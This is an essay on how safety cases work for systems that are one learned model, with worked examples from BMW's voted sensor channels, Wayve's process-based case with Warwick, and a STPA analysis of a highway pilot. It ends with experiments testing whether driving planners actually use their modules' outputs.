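# Safety cases for systems that are one learned model, from end-to-end driving to frontier language models

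## How safety cases rely on components

A safety case (also called an assurance case) is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Regulators of nuclear power, air-traffic control and medical devices require safety cases, and companies that build self-driving cars and large AI models have begun to write them too. The document lets a regulator or an independent assessor check the builder's reasoning, including what supports each claim and where it might be wrong.

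Engineers traditionally divide a machine into components, each with its own stated function, requirements and tests, and the safety case argues from these components to the whole machine. Some newer systems have no components of this kind. In end-to-end driving, one trained network turns sensor data directly into a path or control commands. A frontier language model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, is also one trained network, and nobody has written a specification for any single layer of it. There is no settled way to argue that such a system is safe, in large part because traditional safety cases relied so heavily on components.

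### Claim, argument, evidence

In a safety case, the builder makes a claim, supports it with data or documents as evidence, and gives an argument for why that evidence is enough. A lane-keeping aid, which nudges the steering wheel while a human drives, is a simple example. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) discusses one while explaining the method behind BMW's first "eyes-off" system, which drives the car by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

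The hazard, or potential source of harm, is that the lane-keeping aid wrenches the wheel so hard that the car leaves its lane even though the driver is holding on. The safety case's top claim would be that the aid cannot push the car out of its lane in a way the driver is unable to correct. Two arguments support this claim. The first is that a violent wrench cannot happen, because a simple limiter caps the steering force whatever the rest of the software does. The evidence for this is the limiter's design and test results. The second is that the driver will usually correct a gentle drift, so drifts only have to be rare. The evidence for their rarity is road driving that shows, say, no more than one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours.

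Engineers usually draw larger cases as diagrams, and many use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In GSN, a claim is a box called a goal. A strategy box beneath it explains how the goal splits into subgoals, which are split further until each is directly supported by a piece of evidence, called a solution. Side boxes record the context and the assumptions, such as that the driver has both hands on the wheel. A reason to doubt the claim, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, is called a defeater. The builder writes it into the case and then either answers it or accepts it as remaining risk. Forms of argument that recur across projects become templates called argument patterns, with blanks for the details of the new system.

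The limiter can support the most important claim in this small safety case because it is simple and separate from the lane-finding system. An assessor can be sure the limiter works without knowing how the car finds its lane.

### Passing a goal down

To show that a whole vehicle is safe, engineers conventionally list the hazards, set a tolerable rate for each, and divide that rate among the components involved. They then test each component against its share and argue that components that meet their shares combine into a safe car. Two standards govern most of this work for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a software bug or a broken chip, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but are still not good enough, such as a camera system that misses a pedestrian in low sun.

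*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces one safety goal down to the requirements on a single network, for a car that keeps itself centred in a motorway lane. The car must stay within the safe drivable area with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is one failure in 100 million hours. Perception gets a little under half of that allowance. The probability that its estimate of the car's sideways position is wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 camera frames in a row must not exceed 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The perception system includes a network that detects lane markings, which has its own requirements, including a limit on how many consecutive frames it may miss. A developer can check the lowest-level requirements on a test set. The network must find more than 91% of the real markings, and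 more than 99.5% of the markings it reports must be real.

To convert failures per hour into accuracy per frame, Shahbeigi and her co-workers need a model of how errors persist from one frame to the next. Their cautious version required an accuracy of 0.973, but they settled on 0.889 and rely on safeguards elsewhere in the car, and on offline validation, to cover the difference. A sceptical assessor would question this weak step, but could at least find it, because every figure in the chain refers back to the one above.

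Many safety cases don't show how a component's performance bears on the safety of the whole system. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) take two sample claims from an earlier template for autonomous vehicles: that crashes average at most 89 per million miles, and that an object detector recognises traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template has no step that connects the second number to the first. Salay and colleagues supply a linking argument, which starts from the probability of a crash caused by misperception and divides it among the specific patterns of error that could cause one. One such pattern is missing an oncoming vehicle over several frames while waiting to turn left. Missing a vehicle far down the road may be harmless, in which case the argument excludes it. The whole argument assumes that everything else in the car operates as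 designed, which only makes sense if perception is a separate component.

Software safety engineers sum up the discipline behind these chains in what they call the "4+1" principles:

1. The software's safety requirements must address its contribution to the hazards of the system.
2. The intent of those requirements must survive each step of decomposition into smaller ones.
3. The finished software must satisfy them.
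4. Engineers must find and deal with any hazardous behaviour that the software itself introduces.

The "plus one" governs the other four. Engineers need more confidence in each of them the more the software contributes to the risk.

A learned component makes all of these harder, beginning with the requirements. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states the "semantic gap". They attribute it to an environment too complex and unpredictable to describe in full, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from a person who understands their context to a machine that does not. Programmers of ordinary software can narrow the gap by writing more specification, but developers of a learned component state much of what they want through examples. They may specify "detect every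 pedestrian" through a large set of labelled images, which leaves unspecified anything the set omits.

The remaining principles fare little better. A network can react differently to two inputs that look alike to a person, so it is hard to show that it satisfies a requirement everywhere. Burton and McDermid expect that some of the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour will inevitably stay unknown until the system meets them on the road. They also describe a separate doubt about the safety case itself, over whether its evidence is valid and its reasoning complete. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, trace the gap between learned and conventional systems to the causes of this uncertainty, and expect their proposed extensions to conventional practice only to go some way towards reducing it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024),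 in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put the problem more bluntly. Classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, and for machine learning they report that this is considered infeasible. (The two also developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of building safety cases.)

### What a second channel is worth

If nobody can fully understand the network, testing has to carry more of the argument, and the amount of testing depends heavily on whether the system has parts. Suppose a car may fail to brake for a pedestrian in at most 1 in 100 million encounters. Call that limit p. If the true failure rate were exactly p, the chance of getting through n encounters without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is almost the same as e^(−pn). This is the chance that a car which only just misses the standard passes by luck, so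 testers want it small. Setting it to 5% gives

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

About 3/p trials without a failure support a failure rate below p at 95% confidence. For one network judged as a whole, supporting a failure rate below one in 100 million encounters takes about 300 million encounters without a failure.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives the rule for perception networks. ISO 21448 has the same formula for test driving, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), which reviews ways to shorten such tests. The test encounters have to resemble real ones in kind and frequency, and 99% confidence requires 4.6/p trials. If one hazardous failure occurs before the end, the system has failed the test. The tester may not carry on until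 the average looks better, because every extension gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. Depending on how severe the failure was, the engineers may have to change the system, and the new test starts from zero.

If the car has two channels, such as a camera and a radar that each have their own network, and either one can trigger the brakes, the car misses the pedestrian only when both channels do. If their failures are independent, the probabilities multiply, so two channels that each fail 1 time in 10,000 fail together 1 time in 100 million. By the 3/p rule, each channel needs only about 30,000 trials without a failure. Gottschalk and colleagues note that to be 95% sure of both results at once, testers need 97.5% confidence in each, which takes about 37,000 trials per channel. The total of 74,000 is still about 4,000 times fewer than the 300 million trials needed to test the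 combined system directly.

This argument depends on the two channels failing independently. If their failures have a correlation of r, they fail together with a probability of about 1 in 100 million plus r times 1 in 10,000, so a correlation of just 0.0001 doubles the risk. Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between errors in pairs of real networks that differed increasingly in training data, architecture and starting weights. Even for the most diverse pairs, it was close to 0.60. At that level, the two channels in the example would fail together about 6 times in 100,000 encounters, roughly 6,000 times the limit, and the second channel would add very little protection.

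Those networks were classifying handwritten characters and small photographs, so the figure does not carry over to a car, but the warning still applies. Training the networks to make different mistakes brought the average correlation down to zero but made the individual networks worse. Feeding them different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, though never well enough to deliver the full reduction in testing. Confirming directly that two channels fail together in fewer than 1 in 100 million encounters would again take 300 million encounters, so the case for independence has to come from the design.

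In the design that Werling and colleagues describe, BMW's engineers seek independent failures by using radar, camera and lidar (a laser scanner), which work on different physical principles, and by training each channel's network on a separate data set. The car makes an emergency stop when at least two of the three channels call for one, so a single missed detection cannot prevent a stop and a single false detection cannot cause one. In a simplified illustration, the three sensors watch 1,000 representative pedestrian encounters and miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure rate as (failures + 1)/(trials + 2), which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian about 1.1 times in 100,000. To reach the same estimate for the car as a black box, testers would need about 100,000 stops without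 a failure, roughly 100 times as much data.

The illustration is generous because it assumes full independence and because its result is an average expectation, which is weaker than a 95% bound. But the saving grows as the target tightens, and real targets are tight. In another of BMW's examples, a car is standing half across the lane in a traffic jam. The engineers suppose that this happens once in 50 hours of driving, that a tenth of the resulting crashes would kill someone, and that the hazard may cause at most one fatal crash in a billion hours. The system may then fail to react in at most 5 of every 10 million such encounters. Demonstrating that on the whole car would take about 2 million trials without a failure, and the scene is too rare to wait for on the road and too laborious to stage that often on a track. With three channels, the engineers stage it 1,000 times, measure each channel,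 and combine the results in a simulation.

The simulation also has to model conditions that affect more than one part. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop, and a model that treats these effects as unrelated will underestimate the risk. In BMW's example, the first design was well over the injury budget for the entire car. Because the model had separate parts, the engineers could see that the car's speed contributed most to the risk and that more precise braking would hardly have helped. They capped the car's speed relative to traffic in the neighbouring lanes.

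Betschinske and colleagues rate redundancy lower on one criterion, compatibility with a black box. An engineer using redundancy should know the system's structure well enough to identify the channels and rule out failures they share. A single network may contain no such channels.

### AMLAS and the learned component

A safety case that relies on components can include machine learning. All three of BMW's channels use neural networks. Safety researchers at the University of York developed the best-known method for assuring learned components, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages and gives a GSN argument pattern for each.

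In the first stage, engineers define what the learned component does, the system it belongs to, its surroundings and the hazards involved. In the second, they translate the safety requirements allocated to the component into performance and robustness requirements that a developer can test. The third stage covers the training and test data, which take over much of the role of a specification, and the fourth covers the training itself. In the fifth, the engineers verify the trained model on inputs it has not seen, and in the sixth they check that it still meets the system's requirements once it is installed. The process is iterative, so if verification exposes a weakness in fog, for example, the engineers may go back to tighten the robustness requirement and collect more foggy images.

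The worked example is a road-sign detector. It receives camera images that a separate step has cleaned up, and it passes its findings to a database that combines them with information from other channels before any braking happens. AMLAS starts from existing system safety requirements and produces a safety case for one component. Paterson and colleagues take this approach on principle, because they hold that a safety claim is meaningful only relative to the system around the model and the model's role in it. They say they mainly have in mind traditional components such as image classifiers, not large language models.

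When the learned model is the whole driver, AMLAS has to start from the requirement "drive safely" at stage two, because no surrounding system has narrowed it first. The stages that document the data, the training and the tests remain useful. Burton and McDermid likewise limited their own proposals to machine learning for specific tasks, and set end-to-end applications aside as the source of "a raft of open issues".

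### Four losses

"End-to-end" covers two designs that differ in how much of the older argument still applies to them. A single learned model is one trained network that maps inputs to actions or text and has no internal parts with separately stated requirements. A modular end-to-end system is a driving network with named modules, such as perception and planning, that its developers train jointly. Testers can inspect what passes between the modules, such as a list of detected vehicles. Joint training makes this inspection less useful, because the planner may learn to rely on quirks in the perception module's output. A perception module that passes its own test might therefore still work badly with a planner from another training run.

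A safety case for a single learned model loses four things, the first of which is *allocated requirements*. The limit of 1 failure in 100 million applies only to the whole system, because the model has no parts to which an engineer could assign a share of it. The second of the 4+1 principles, that a requirement's intent should be preserved when the requirement is broken down, therefore does not apply.

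*Local tests* are also lost. Every test has to measure the failure rate of the whole system, which is where the figure of 300 million encounters comes from. When a test fails, the engineers learn that the network drove badly in that scene, but they have no equivalent of BMW's breakdown by part to show whether it failed to detect the obstacle or detected it and chose the wrong path.

Safety cases also rely on components for the *containment of faults*. In BMW's voted design, an error in one channel cannot reach the brakes unless a second channel makes the same error. Werling and colleagues count on this for software bugs and hardware faults as well as for missed pedestrians. A single network has no such internal boundary. Engineers can put a guard outside it, a separate mechanism that checks, changes or blocks the model's proposed outputs, but this adds a component, and the safety case can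 rely on the guard only to the extent that the guard is effective.

Finally, a single learned model lacks *limits on what a change can affect*. Salay and colleagues designed their linking argument to stay stable when a component changes, so a team that swaps one object detector for another can keep most of the case and replace the evidence about the detector. Retraining a single network, by contrast, can alter all of its weights at once, so a fix for roundabouts may change how the car behaves at traffic lights. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour enough to make earlier results unrepresentative. Under a strict reading of the 3/p rule, developers must therefore restart the count of clean trials with every new version, and they release new versions often.

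A frontier language model shares all four losses. Its developer may require that it never give working instructions for a nerve agent, but cannot assign that requirement to any one part of the network. Testers can only test the model as a whole. A flaw left by training may appear in any conversation, and further training to make the model more helpful can also change what it refuses. Statistical testing is also weaker for language models than for cars. The 3/p rule assumes that failures occur by chance, in tests that resemble ordinary use. Unlike pedestrians around a car, people who want to misuse a language model deliberately look for inputs that make it fail, and they can try thousands of wordings.

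## Wayve's driving model, argued by development stage

When a driving system has no separate parts to argue about, its safety case can be organised around the work of building it. Engineers write requirements, collect data, plan tests and set up monitoring, and each of these jobs leaves records that an assessor can check. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) organises a whole safety case around these jobs. Its example is AV2.0, from Wayve, a British company that has worked on end-to-end driving since 2017. In AV2.0, a single neural network, trained directly from data, does all the driving tasks. Six of the paper's seven authors work at the University of Warwick, and the seventh is a safety engineer at Wayve.

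Chen and colleagues note that end-to-end systems lack validated standards and guidance, so a developer can't show that one is safe just by complying with existing standards. The researchers still borrow heavily from those standards, mostly to list the stages of development.

### Assurance 2.0

The framework builds on Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's revision of the claim, argument and evidence format. Every step of the argument has to be one of five kinds of block. For a self-driving car, they might look like this:

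| Block | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes an abstract claim specific | "The car is safe" becomes "the car injures fewer people per mile than human drivers in the same city" |
| Substitution | Swaps a claim for an equivalent or more useful one | "The car stops for pedestrians in London" becomes "the car stops for pedestrians in a simulation of London" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into simpler ones | "The car handles junctions" becomes separate claims about traffic lights, roundabouts and give-way lines |
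| Calculation | Supports a claim with numbers | 300 million clean encounters support a failure rate below 1 in 100 million |
| Evidence incorporation | Ties a claim to data or documents | A test log supports "the car completed 500 simulated roundabouts without a collision" |

Most of these steps depend on an unstated assumption, which Assurance 2.0 requires the builder to state as a side claim. The substitution in the table needs a side claim that the simulation resembles London closely enough. A defeater might be that simulated pedestrians never step out from behind a parked van. The builder then has to fix the simulation, show that the omission doesn't matter, or accept the doubt as remaining risk.

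Bloomfield and Rushby want builders to look for such doubts, because people who write safety cases tend to collect evidence for what they already believe. They call the goal indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement that the system is safe.

### From one claim to 150 subcases

Assurance 2.0 specifies what makes a step in the argument sound but doesn't list the claims a safety case must contain. Chen and colleagues try to supply that list by dividing the case at three levels.

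The safety case starts with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe, then uses a substitution block to replace it with the claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements. The side claim is that those requirements are complete and correct. Much of the case depends on this side claim, since a car can meet every listed requirement and still be dangerous if the list leaves something out. Burton and McDermid's semantic gap also reappears here, because nobody knows how to write a complete list of requirements for driving through a city.

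At the first level, the claim splits into three phases of a vehicle's life. At the second, each phase splits into stages that Chen and colleagues take from international standards, fifteen in all:

| Phase | Stages |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Elicitation, analysis, specification, checking, management |
| Verification and validation | Analysis of what needs testing, planning, test case design, preparation of the test environment, test execution, closure |
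| Post-deployment | Operational monitoring, incident handling, change management, updates and maintenance |

Engineers usually place a development phase between requirements and testing. Chen and colleagues fold it into the requirements phase, and training the network is not one of their fifteen stages. Training determines how an AV2.0 car drives, so a simplification that might be harmless for ordinary software matters here.

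The third level comes from factory quality control, where engineers trace a defect to people, machines, methods, materials, measurement or the environment. Chen and colleagues adapt the scheme to office work. At each stage, people use machines (including software tools) and follow a method to turn input materials, such as customer requests, into output materials, such as a requirements document. "Environment" here means the organisation's policies and working conditions, not weather or roads.

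Measurement is treated differently from the other five factors. Each of those has a side claim that somebody has checked its evidence and found it good enough. Each stage therefore has five subcases about the factors and five about measuring them, so the 15 stages need at least 150 subcases. Defeaters would add more. Chen and colleagues keep the material in 15 Excel worksheets, one for each factor in each phase.

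AMLAS also follows a life cycle, but only for the learned component. The Warwick framework covers the whole vehicle programme, including who runs the tests and whether they are qualified.

### Three branches, down to the evidence

Chen and colleagues published three of the fifteen worksheets. One branch from each runs as follows, always starting from the claims that the vehicle is acceptably safe and that it meets its requirements:

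| | Requirements and data | Testers | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase | Requirements | Verification and validation | Post-deployment |
| Stage | Requirement analysis | Test case design | Operational monitoring |
| Factor | Materials | People | Methods |
| Claim | The documents for this stage are appropriate | The people responsible are appropriate | The monitoring process is appropriate |
| Evidence | The prioritised requirements | The test analyst's résumé | A description of the statistical monitoring |
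| Measurement claim | The requirements meet published quality criteria | The analyst is suitably qualified and experienced | The description has passed an audit |
| Measurement evidence | A validation report and a dataset scoring report | A report of the qualification check | An audit report against two standards |

The requirements worksheet begins with two descriptions. One covers the car's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is meant to drive in, and the other covers how it should behave there. Reviewers check that both descriptions are complete and clear. Analysts then refine and rank the requirements, and reviewers check the result against quality criteria from standards, such as whether each requirement covers a single need. Later, auditors inspect the change logs and the matrix that traces each requirement to its origin.

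Chen and colleagues call the dataset the key artefact of an end-to-end system, yet the worksheet doesn't list it as evidence. It lists only the dataset's score, alongside the validation report, as a check on the ranked requirements. An assessor would probably want a separate branch for the data, with claims about where the recordings came from and whether any test scenes had leaked into training.

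The testers' worksheet is the simplest. A test manager needs a relevant degree, experience managing tests of complex systems that include AI, an understanding of end-to-end networks, competence in risk-based testing, and the ability to lead a team. Each person's résumé serves as evidence. Interviewers or a workshop assess the person against the criteria for the role and write a report, which serves as the measure of that evidence.

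The monitoring methods include logging data from every vehicle in real time, pooling it across the fleet, and using statistical process control, which tracks a performance measure over time and raises an alarm when it leaves its normal range. After a crash, investigators apply established methods of accident analysis, and engineers then change the system, retest it and update the safety case. In each row of the worksheet, the evidence is a document describing the technique, and an auditor confirms that the document meets the standards. The worksheet doesn't include results such as how many times the cars braked too late, although the monitoring it describes would presumably produce them.

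### OASISS and the question of enough data

The dataset score comes from OASISS (ODD-based AI Safety In autonomouS Systems), a method that Warwick and Wayve developed in DriveSafeAI, a joint £1.9 million project. According to the University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025), the method has three steps.

Assessors first check completeness, which means that the training and test scenarios include the conditions the car is likely to meet, even those it is not designed for. A car may not be designed for snow, but if it will drive in London, where it occasionally snows, its datasets should include snowy scenarios. Assessors then check representativeness, which means that the scenarios contain conditions in realistic proportions, such as the right amount of rain. Finally, the developer can write an acceptability argument for any gap, explaining why the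 system is safe anyway.

*OASISS micro parameters and the real work of safer autonomy*, a blog post by MATT3R, which sells driving data, adds that assessors score completeness as a series of yes-or-no answers. Some of these concern small details that an ODD description would normally omit, such as worn lane markings or how reflective a pedestrian's clothing is.

Representativeness is harder to measure, because nobody knows the true proportions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, divide driving conditions into categories, such as "rain, urban, night", and compare each category's share of the scenarios with its estimated share of real driving. One of their measures is the total variation distance:

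D = ½ Σ |πₖ − θₖ|

πₖ is the share of scenarios in category k, and θₖ is the share of real driving in that category. D is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they do not overlap. If 10% of the scenarios are rainy and it rains on 30% of real trips, D is 0.2.

To estimate θ, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine observed trips with a range of prior guesses, because a single guess would be hard to defend. The estimate for a category is (n₀y₀ + k)/(n₀ + n), where k of the n observed trips fall in the category, y₀ is the prior guess at its share, and n₀ is the number of trips that guess counts for. Suppose the engineers think rain falls on 10% to 50% of trips, and give that guess the weight of 10 trips. If they then observe 10 trips, 3 of them rainy, the estimate runs from 20% to 40%, and D from 0.1 to 0.3. If they instead observe 1,000 trips, 300 of them rainy, both ends of the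 range for D are about 0.2. The engineers can therefore treat a wide range as a sign that they need more data.

This improves on calling a dataset "representative", but it works best for common conditions. The paper's worked example has five factors with two values each, giving 32 categories. Twenty such factors would give more than a million categories, most of which would contain no observed trips, so their estimates would come almost entirely from the prior.

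D is also insensitive to rare hazards. If a hazard occurs on 1 trip in 10,000 and the scenarios leave it out, D rises by only about 0.0001, even if that hazard causes most of the deaths. The completeness check may catch the omission, but only if someone thought to list the hazard.

The University of Warwick overstates what OASISS can do when it announces that the method will determine whether a self-driving system "is safe enough to operate". OASISS assesses only the data, so a dataset would get the same score even if two networks trained on it had very different driving records. Warwick advertises the method as "system-agnostic", and it can be used for end-to-end systems because it does not examine the network. For the same reason, a good score can only be a small part of an argument about how the car drives.

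### What a sound process proves

The published parts of the case have the same difficulty. If Wayve trained its network twice with the same staff, data and methods, changing only the random starting weights, one network might be worse at handling cyclists who swerve around a pothole. The requirements, résumés, dataset scores and audit reports would be the same for both, so an assessor could not use them to decide which network to deploy, or whether to deploy either.

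Process evidence is more relevant to ordinary software, because a qualified engineer can often spot mistakes in a colleague's code but not in a network's billions of weights. Careful work on requirements and data makes a good network more likely, but there is no established way to convert that higher likelihood into a failure rate. Chen and colleagues do not attempt it, and none of the three published subcases contains a calculation.

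I don't think this makes the process evidence worthless.

 

A high pass rate in driving tests means little if test scenes have leaked into the training data or the testers don't understand the limits of their simulator. Evidence about people and methods can answer these doubts, but there must be some driving results for it to support.

Chen and colleagues give test results as an example of "materials", so those results would belong in the framework's worksheet on materials for verification and validation, under test execution. That worksheet is not among the three published, and the paper reports no driving results. For a single learned model, most of the support for the safety case would have to come from this branch.

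The published worksheets have no column for defeaters either, although defeaters are a large part of what distinguishes Assurance 2.0 from earlier formats. One obvious defeater for the requirements branch, which nothing in the three subcases would address, is that the network met its requirements in testing by relying on a cue that happens to be present in the test scenes, such as the paint colour of London's bus lanes.

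Chen and colleagues claim that their three levels cover the safety arguments exhaustively. The levels do make it hard to overlook a stage of the work. A team that fills in every row will notice, for example, if nobody has checked the testers' tools. But the team could still miss a hazard, such as a horse on the road, because the rows list activities rather than hazards.

The argument has another weakness when the model is updated. To assess the impact of a change, Chen and colleagues recommend hazard analysis, use cases and functional decomposition, which breaks a system down by what it does. Engineers can list driving functions, such as merging and overtaking, but retraining a single network may change any of them. The résumés and descriptions of methods would carry over to the new version almost unchanged.

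The paper acknowledges some of these limits. It describes its current measures of confidence as qualitative and insufficient for arguments that rest on complex evidence, and calls for future work to find numerical ones. The software to turn the worksheets into diagrams is also still to come. Some automatic checking would help, because in the published testers' worksheet the row for test execution repeats the claim about test environment setup from the row above.

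### Wayve's public case and its cars in London

DriveSafeAI was meant to cover more than data and process. Autonomous Vehicle International reported in September 2024 that the project's four pillars were scenario generation, architecture, model evaluation and simulator validation. The last two are directly relevant to the missing driving results. Innovate UK Business Connect's *DriveSafeAI* describes the project as a response to the need for independent safety validation. But Wayve leads the project, so an outside assessor would still have to judge the results.

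Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital that the company needs an architecture that remains end-to-end but is functionally safe and supports a "robust behavioral safety case". The phrase suggests a somewhat different argument, based on how the car drives, which the published subcases lack. Wayve also refers to its own safety case in a job advertisement, *Robotaxi Safety Programme Lead*, and says the new employee will turn it into a programme that meets its partners' requirements.

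Uber, one of those partners, began offering rides with Wayve in London on 3 September 2026, anywhere except the airports, in electric Fords that Wayve's system drives. On safety, Wayve (2026) points to Uber's guidelines, which every autonomous vehicle on Uber's network must meet. A licensed driver stays behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and Transport for London has approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year supervised trial, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026).

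The trial will produce the kind of evidence that the published subcases leave out, but not much of it. If all 15 cars drove ten hours a day for a year, they would cover about 55,000 hours. Even if the drivers never had to prevent a crash and Wayve left the network unchanged all year, the 3/p rule would support only a claim of fewer than about one dangerous failure per 18,000 hours. The lane-centring car that Shahbeigi and her co-workers analysed was allowed one failure in 100 million hours, a target more than 5,000 times stricter.

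For now, the safety of the rides depends on both the network and the driver. Wayve plans to offer its software in private cars from 2027, at first in supervised form (Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, *UK self-driving firm Wayve secures $1.5B to deploy its global autonomy platform*), so the safety of those first cars will also depend on both. Mercedes-Benz has since agreed to put the system in production cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*). In the Warwick framework, "people" means the staff who build and test the system. A safety case for these cars would also need evidence about their owners, including how quickly they notice a mistake after months without one.

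## A highway pilot, argued by the network's modules

A hazard analysis starts from what could go wrong on the road, rather than from the work of development as the Warwick framework does. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a Level 3 highway pilot that steers, accelerates and brakes by itself. Level 3 means that the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver has to take over when prompted.

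The highway pilot uses a modular end-to-end network to drive. Kou and colleagues attach hazards and requirements to the network's individual modules, which lets them recover some of the older approach of arguing safety component by component. This works only if each module does what its name suggests.

### From losses to requirements

The method builds on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control. Nothing has to break. A car can run its software exactly as written and still brake a second too late. The analyst works through six steps:

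1. List the losses to prevent. Kou and colleagues have four: injury, damage to the car, traffic violations or disruption, and loss of users' trust.
2. List the hazards that could lead to those losses. The highway pilot has six, including drifting out of position in the lane, keeping too little distance from other road users and driving outside the ODD.
3. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command, what carries it out and what feedback comes back.
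4. Find the unsafe control actions. A command can cause a hazard if it is missing, wrong or badly timed, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
5. Look for the causes of each unsafe action.
6. Write safety requirements that address those causes.

An ordinary STPA of this car would draw the network as one box that sends commands to the steering and brakes. Kou and colleagues extend the drawing in two directions. They add the stages of development, so that a developer's decision also counts as a control action:

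| Stage | Control action | How it can be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Choosing which scenes to model | The scenes leave out vehicles weaving across each other at ramps |
| Data preparation | Combining sensor data | Sensors disagree at high speed and the software fails to resolve the conflict |
| Closed-loop training | Training the perception module | The module is poor at detecting small debris |
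| Verification | Checking planned paths | The checker misses a conflict in dense traffic |
| Deployment | Asking the driver to take over | No prompt comes when the car leaves its ODD |

They also divide the network itself into a perception module, a navigation module, and a combined module for prediction and planning. The analyst can then ask how training might leave each module unsafe and what happens if information passes between them too slowly.

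### A van on the slip road

Suppose the car is cruising in the slow lane when a van on the slip road starts to move into that lane. The network predicts that the van will wait, so the car holds its speed and the gap closes. The analysis traces this to an unsafe control action during training, which left the prediction and planning module bad at predicting other vehicles' lane changes. That action leads to two of the six hazards: keeping too little distance and driving an unreasonable path. The possible losses include injury and damage to the car.

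Kou and colleagues give four possible causes. The training data may contain too few complicated lane changes, the model may be too simple to detect the early signs of one, information may arrive late from another module, or the loss function may put too little weight on predicting lane changes. (The loss function is the score that training minimises, and is unrelated to the losses in STPA.) Each cause has its own requirement. For the last, developers must redesign the loss function to make lane-change predictions more accurate at high speed.

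On the road, a trajectory monitor checks whether the planned path is reasonable. It is the natural choice for catching a plan to drive into a closing gap, though Kou and colleagues don't match monitors to individual requirements. Depending on the risk, the system might ask the driver to take over, reduce its performance or switch itself off. Engineers can use what the monitor catches to improve the library of test scenes.

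The published tables give a complete chain like this for 6 of the 14 unsafe control actions. Kou and colleagues link another, training that favours efficient cruising over safe merging, to three hazards, but they publish no cause or requirement for it.

An assessor can see from the chain why the loss function matters, but not how good the predictions have to be. Shahbeigi and her co-workers ended with figures that a developer could check on a test set, whereas "redesign the loss function" sets no threshold to meet. Giving lane changes extra weight in the loss may also make the network worse at something else.

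This analysis could support a safety case but is not one itself. It includes no claim about acceptable risk and no test results. Kou and colleagues say the case study validates their method because it revealed hazards that traditional approaches would overlook. But they report no ordinary STPA of the same function for comparison, and no measurement of whether the requirements made a car safer. They leave quantitative methods for future work.

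### What the modules contribute to the path

The requirement on lane-change prediction reduces risk only if the planned path depends on those predictions. In a conventional car it does, because the planner has little other information. A jointly trained planner may receive much richer signals from the rest of the network and learn to use whichever ones help it plan. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), most modern networks keep plenty of internal structure, but training shapes that structure around the final path.

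In an extreme case, the named module has no direct effect on the driving. According to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), PARA-Drive learns perception, prediction and planning in parallel, then runs only its planning module on the road. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) warn in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* that a better prediction module does not necessarily improve the whole system, even where the modules feed each other.

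The direct way to test whether the planner uses a module's output is to alter that output and see whether the path changes. *CausalVAD* (2026) added noise to the features that a small driving network, VAD-tiny, uses to relate the car to its surroundings. At the highest noise level, disturbing the features for other vehicles raised the collision rate from 0.44% to 1.87%, and disturbing those for the map raised it to 2.37%. The planner clearly uses these features, but the experiment doesn't show that it uses them sensibly, since heavy noise would disrupt most networks.

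In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied SparseDrive, a network that keeps a separate internal record for each vehicle or pedestrian it detects. They deleted the records one at a time over 81 recorded frames, and used a simple physical rule, based on factors such as position and time to collision, to identify which of these agents could matter. Deleting a relevant agent's record changed the path by 4.6% on average, against 0.5% for an irrelevant one, so the records do roughly represent the agents they are assigned to.

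However, in an average frame, the most influential irrelevant agent changed the path by 4.8%, as much as a typical relevant one. This comparison is a little unfair because it sets the largest of dozens of values against an average. The rule for judging relevance may also wrongly exclude a vehicle beside the car that would matter in a lane change. Still, some of the planner's decisions depended on objects that should not have affected them. When Guo and colleagues hid the suspicious agents from the planner, its average distance from the human driver's path changed by less than 0.1 metres, so the problem would not have shown up in the usual accuracy score.

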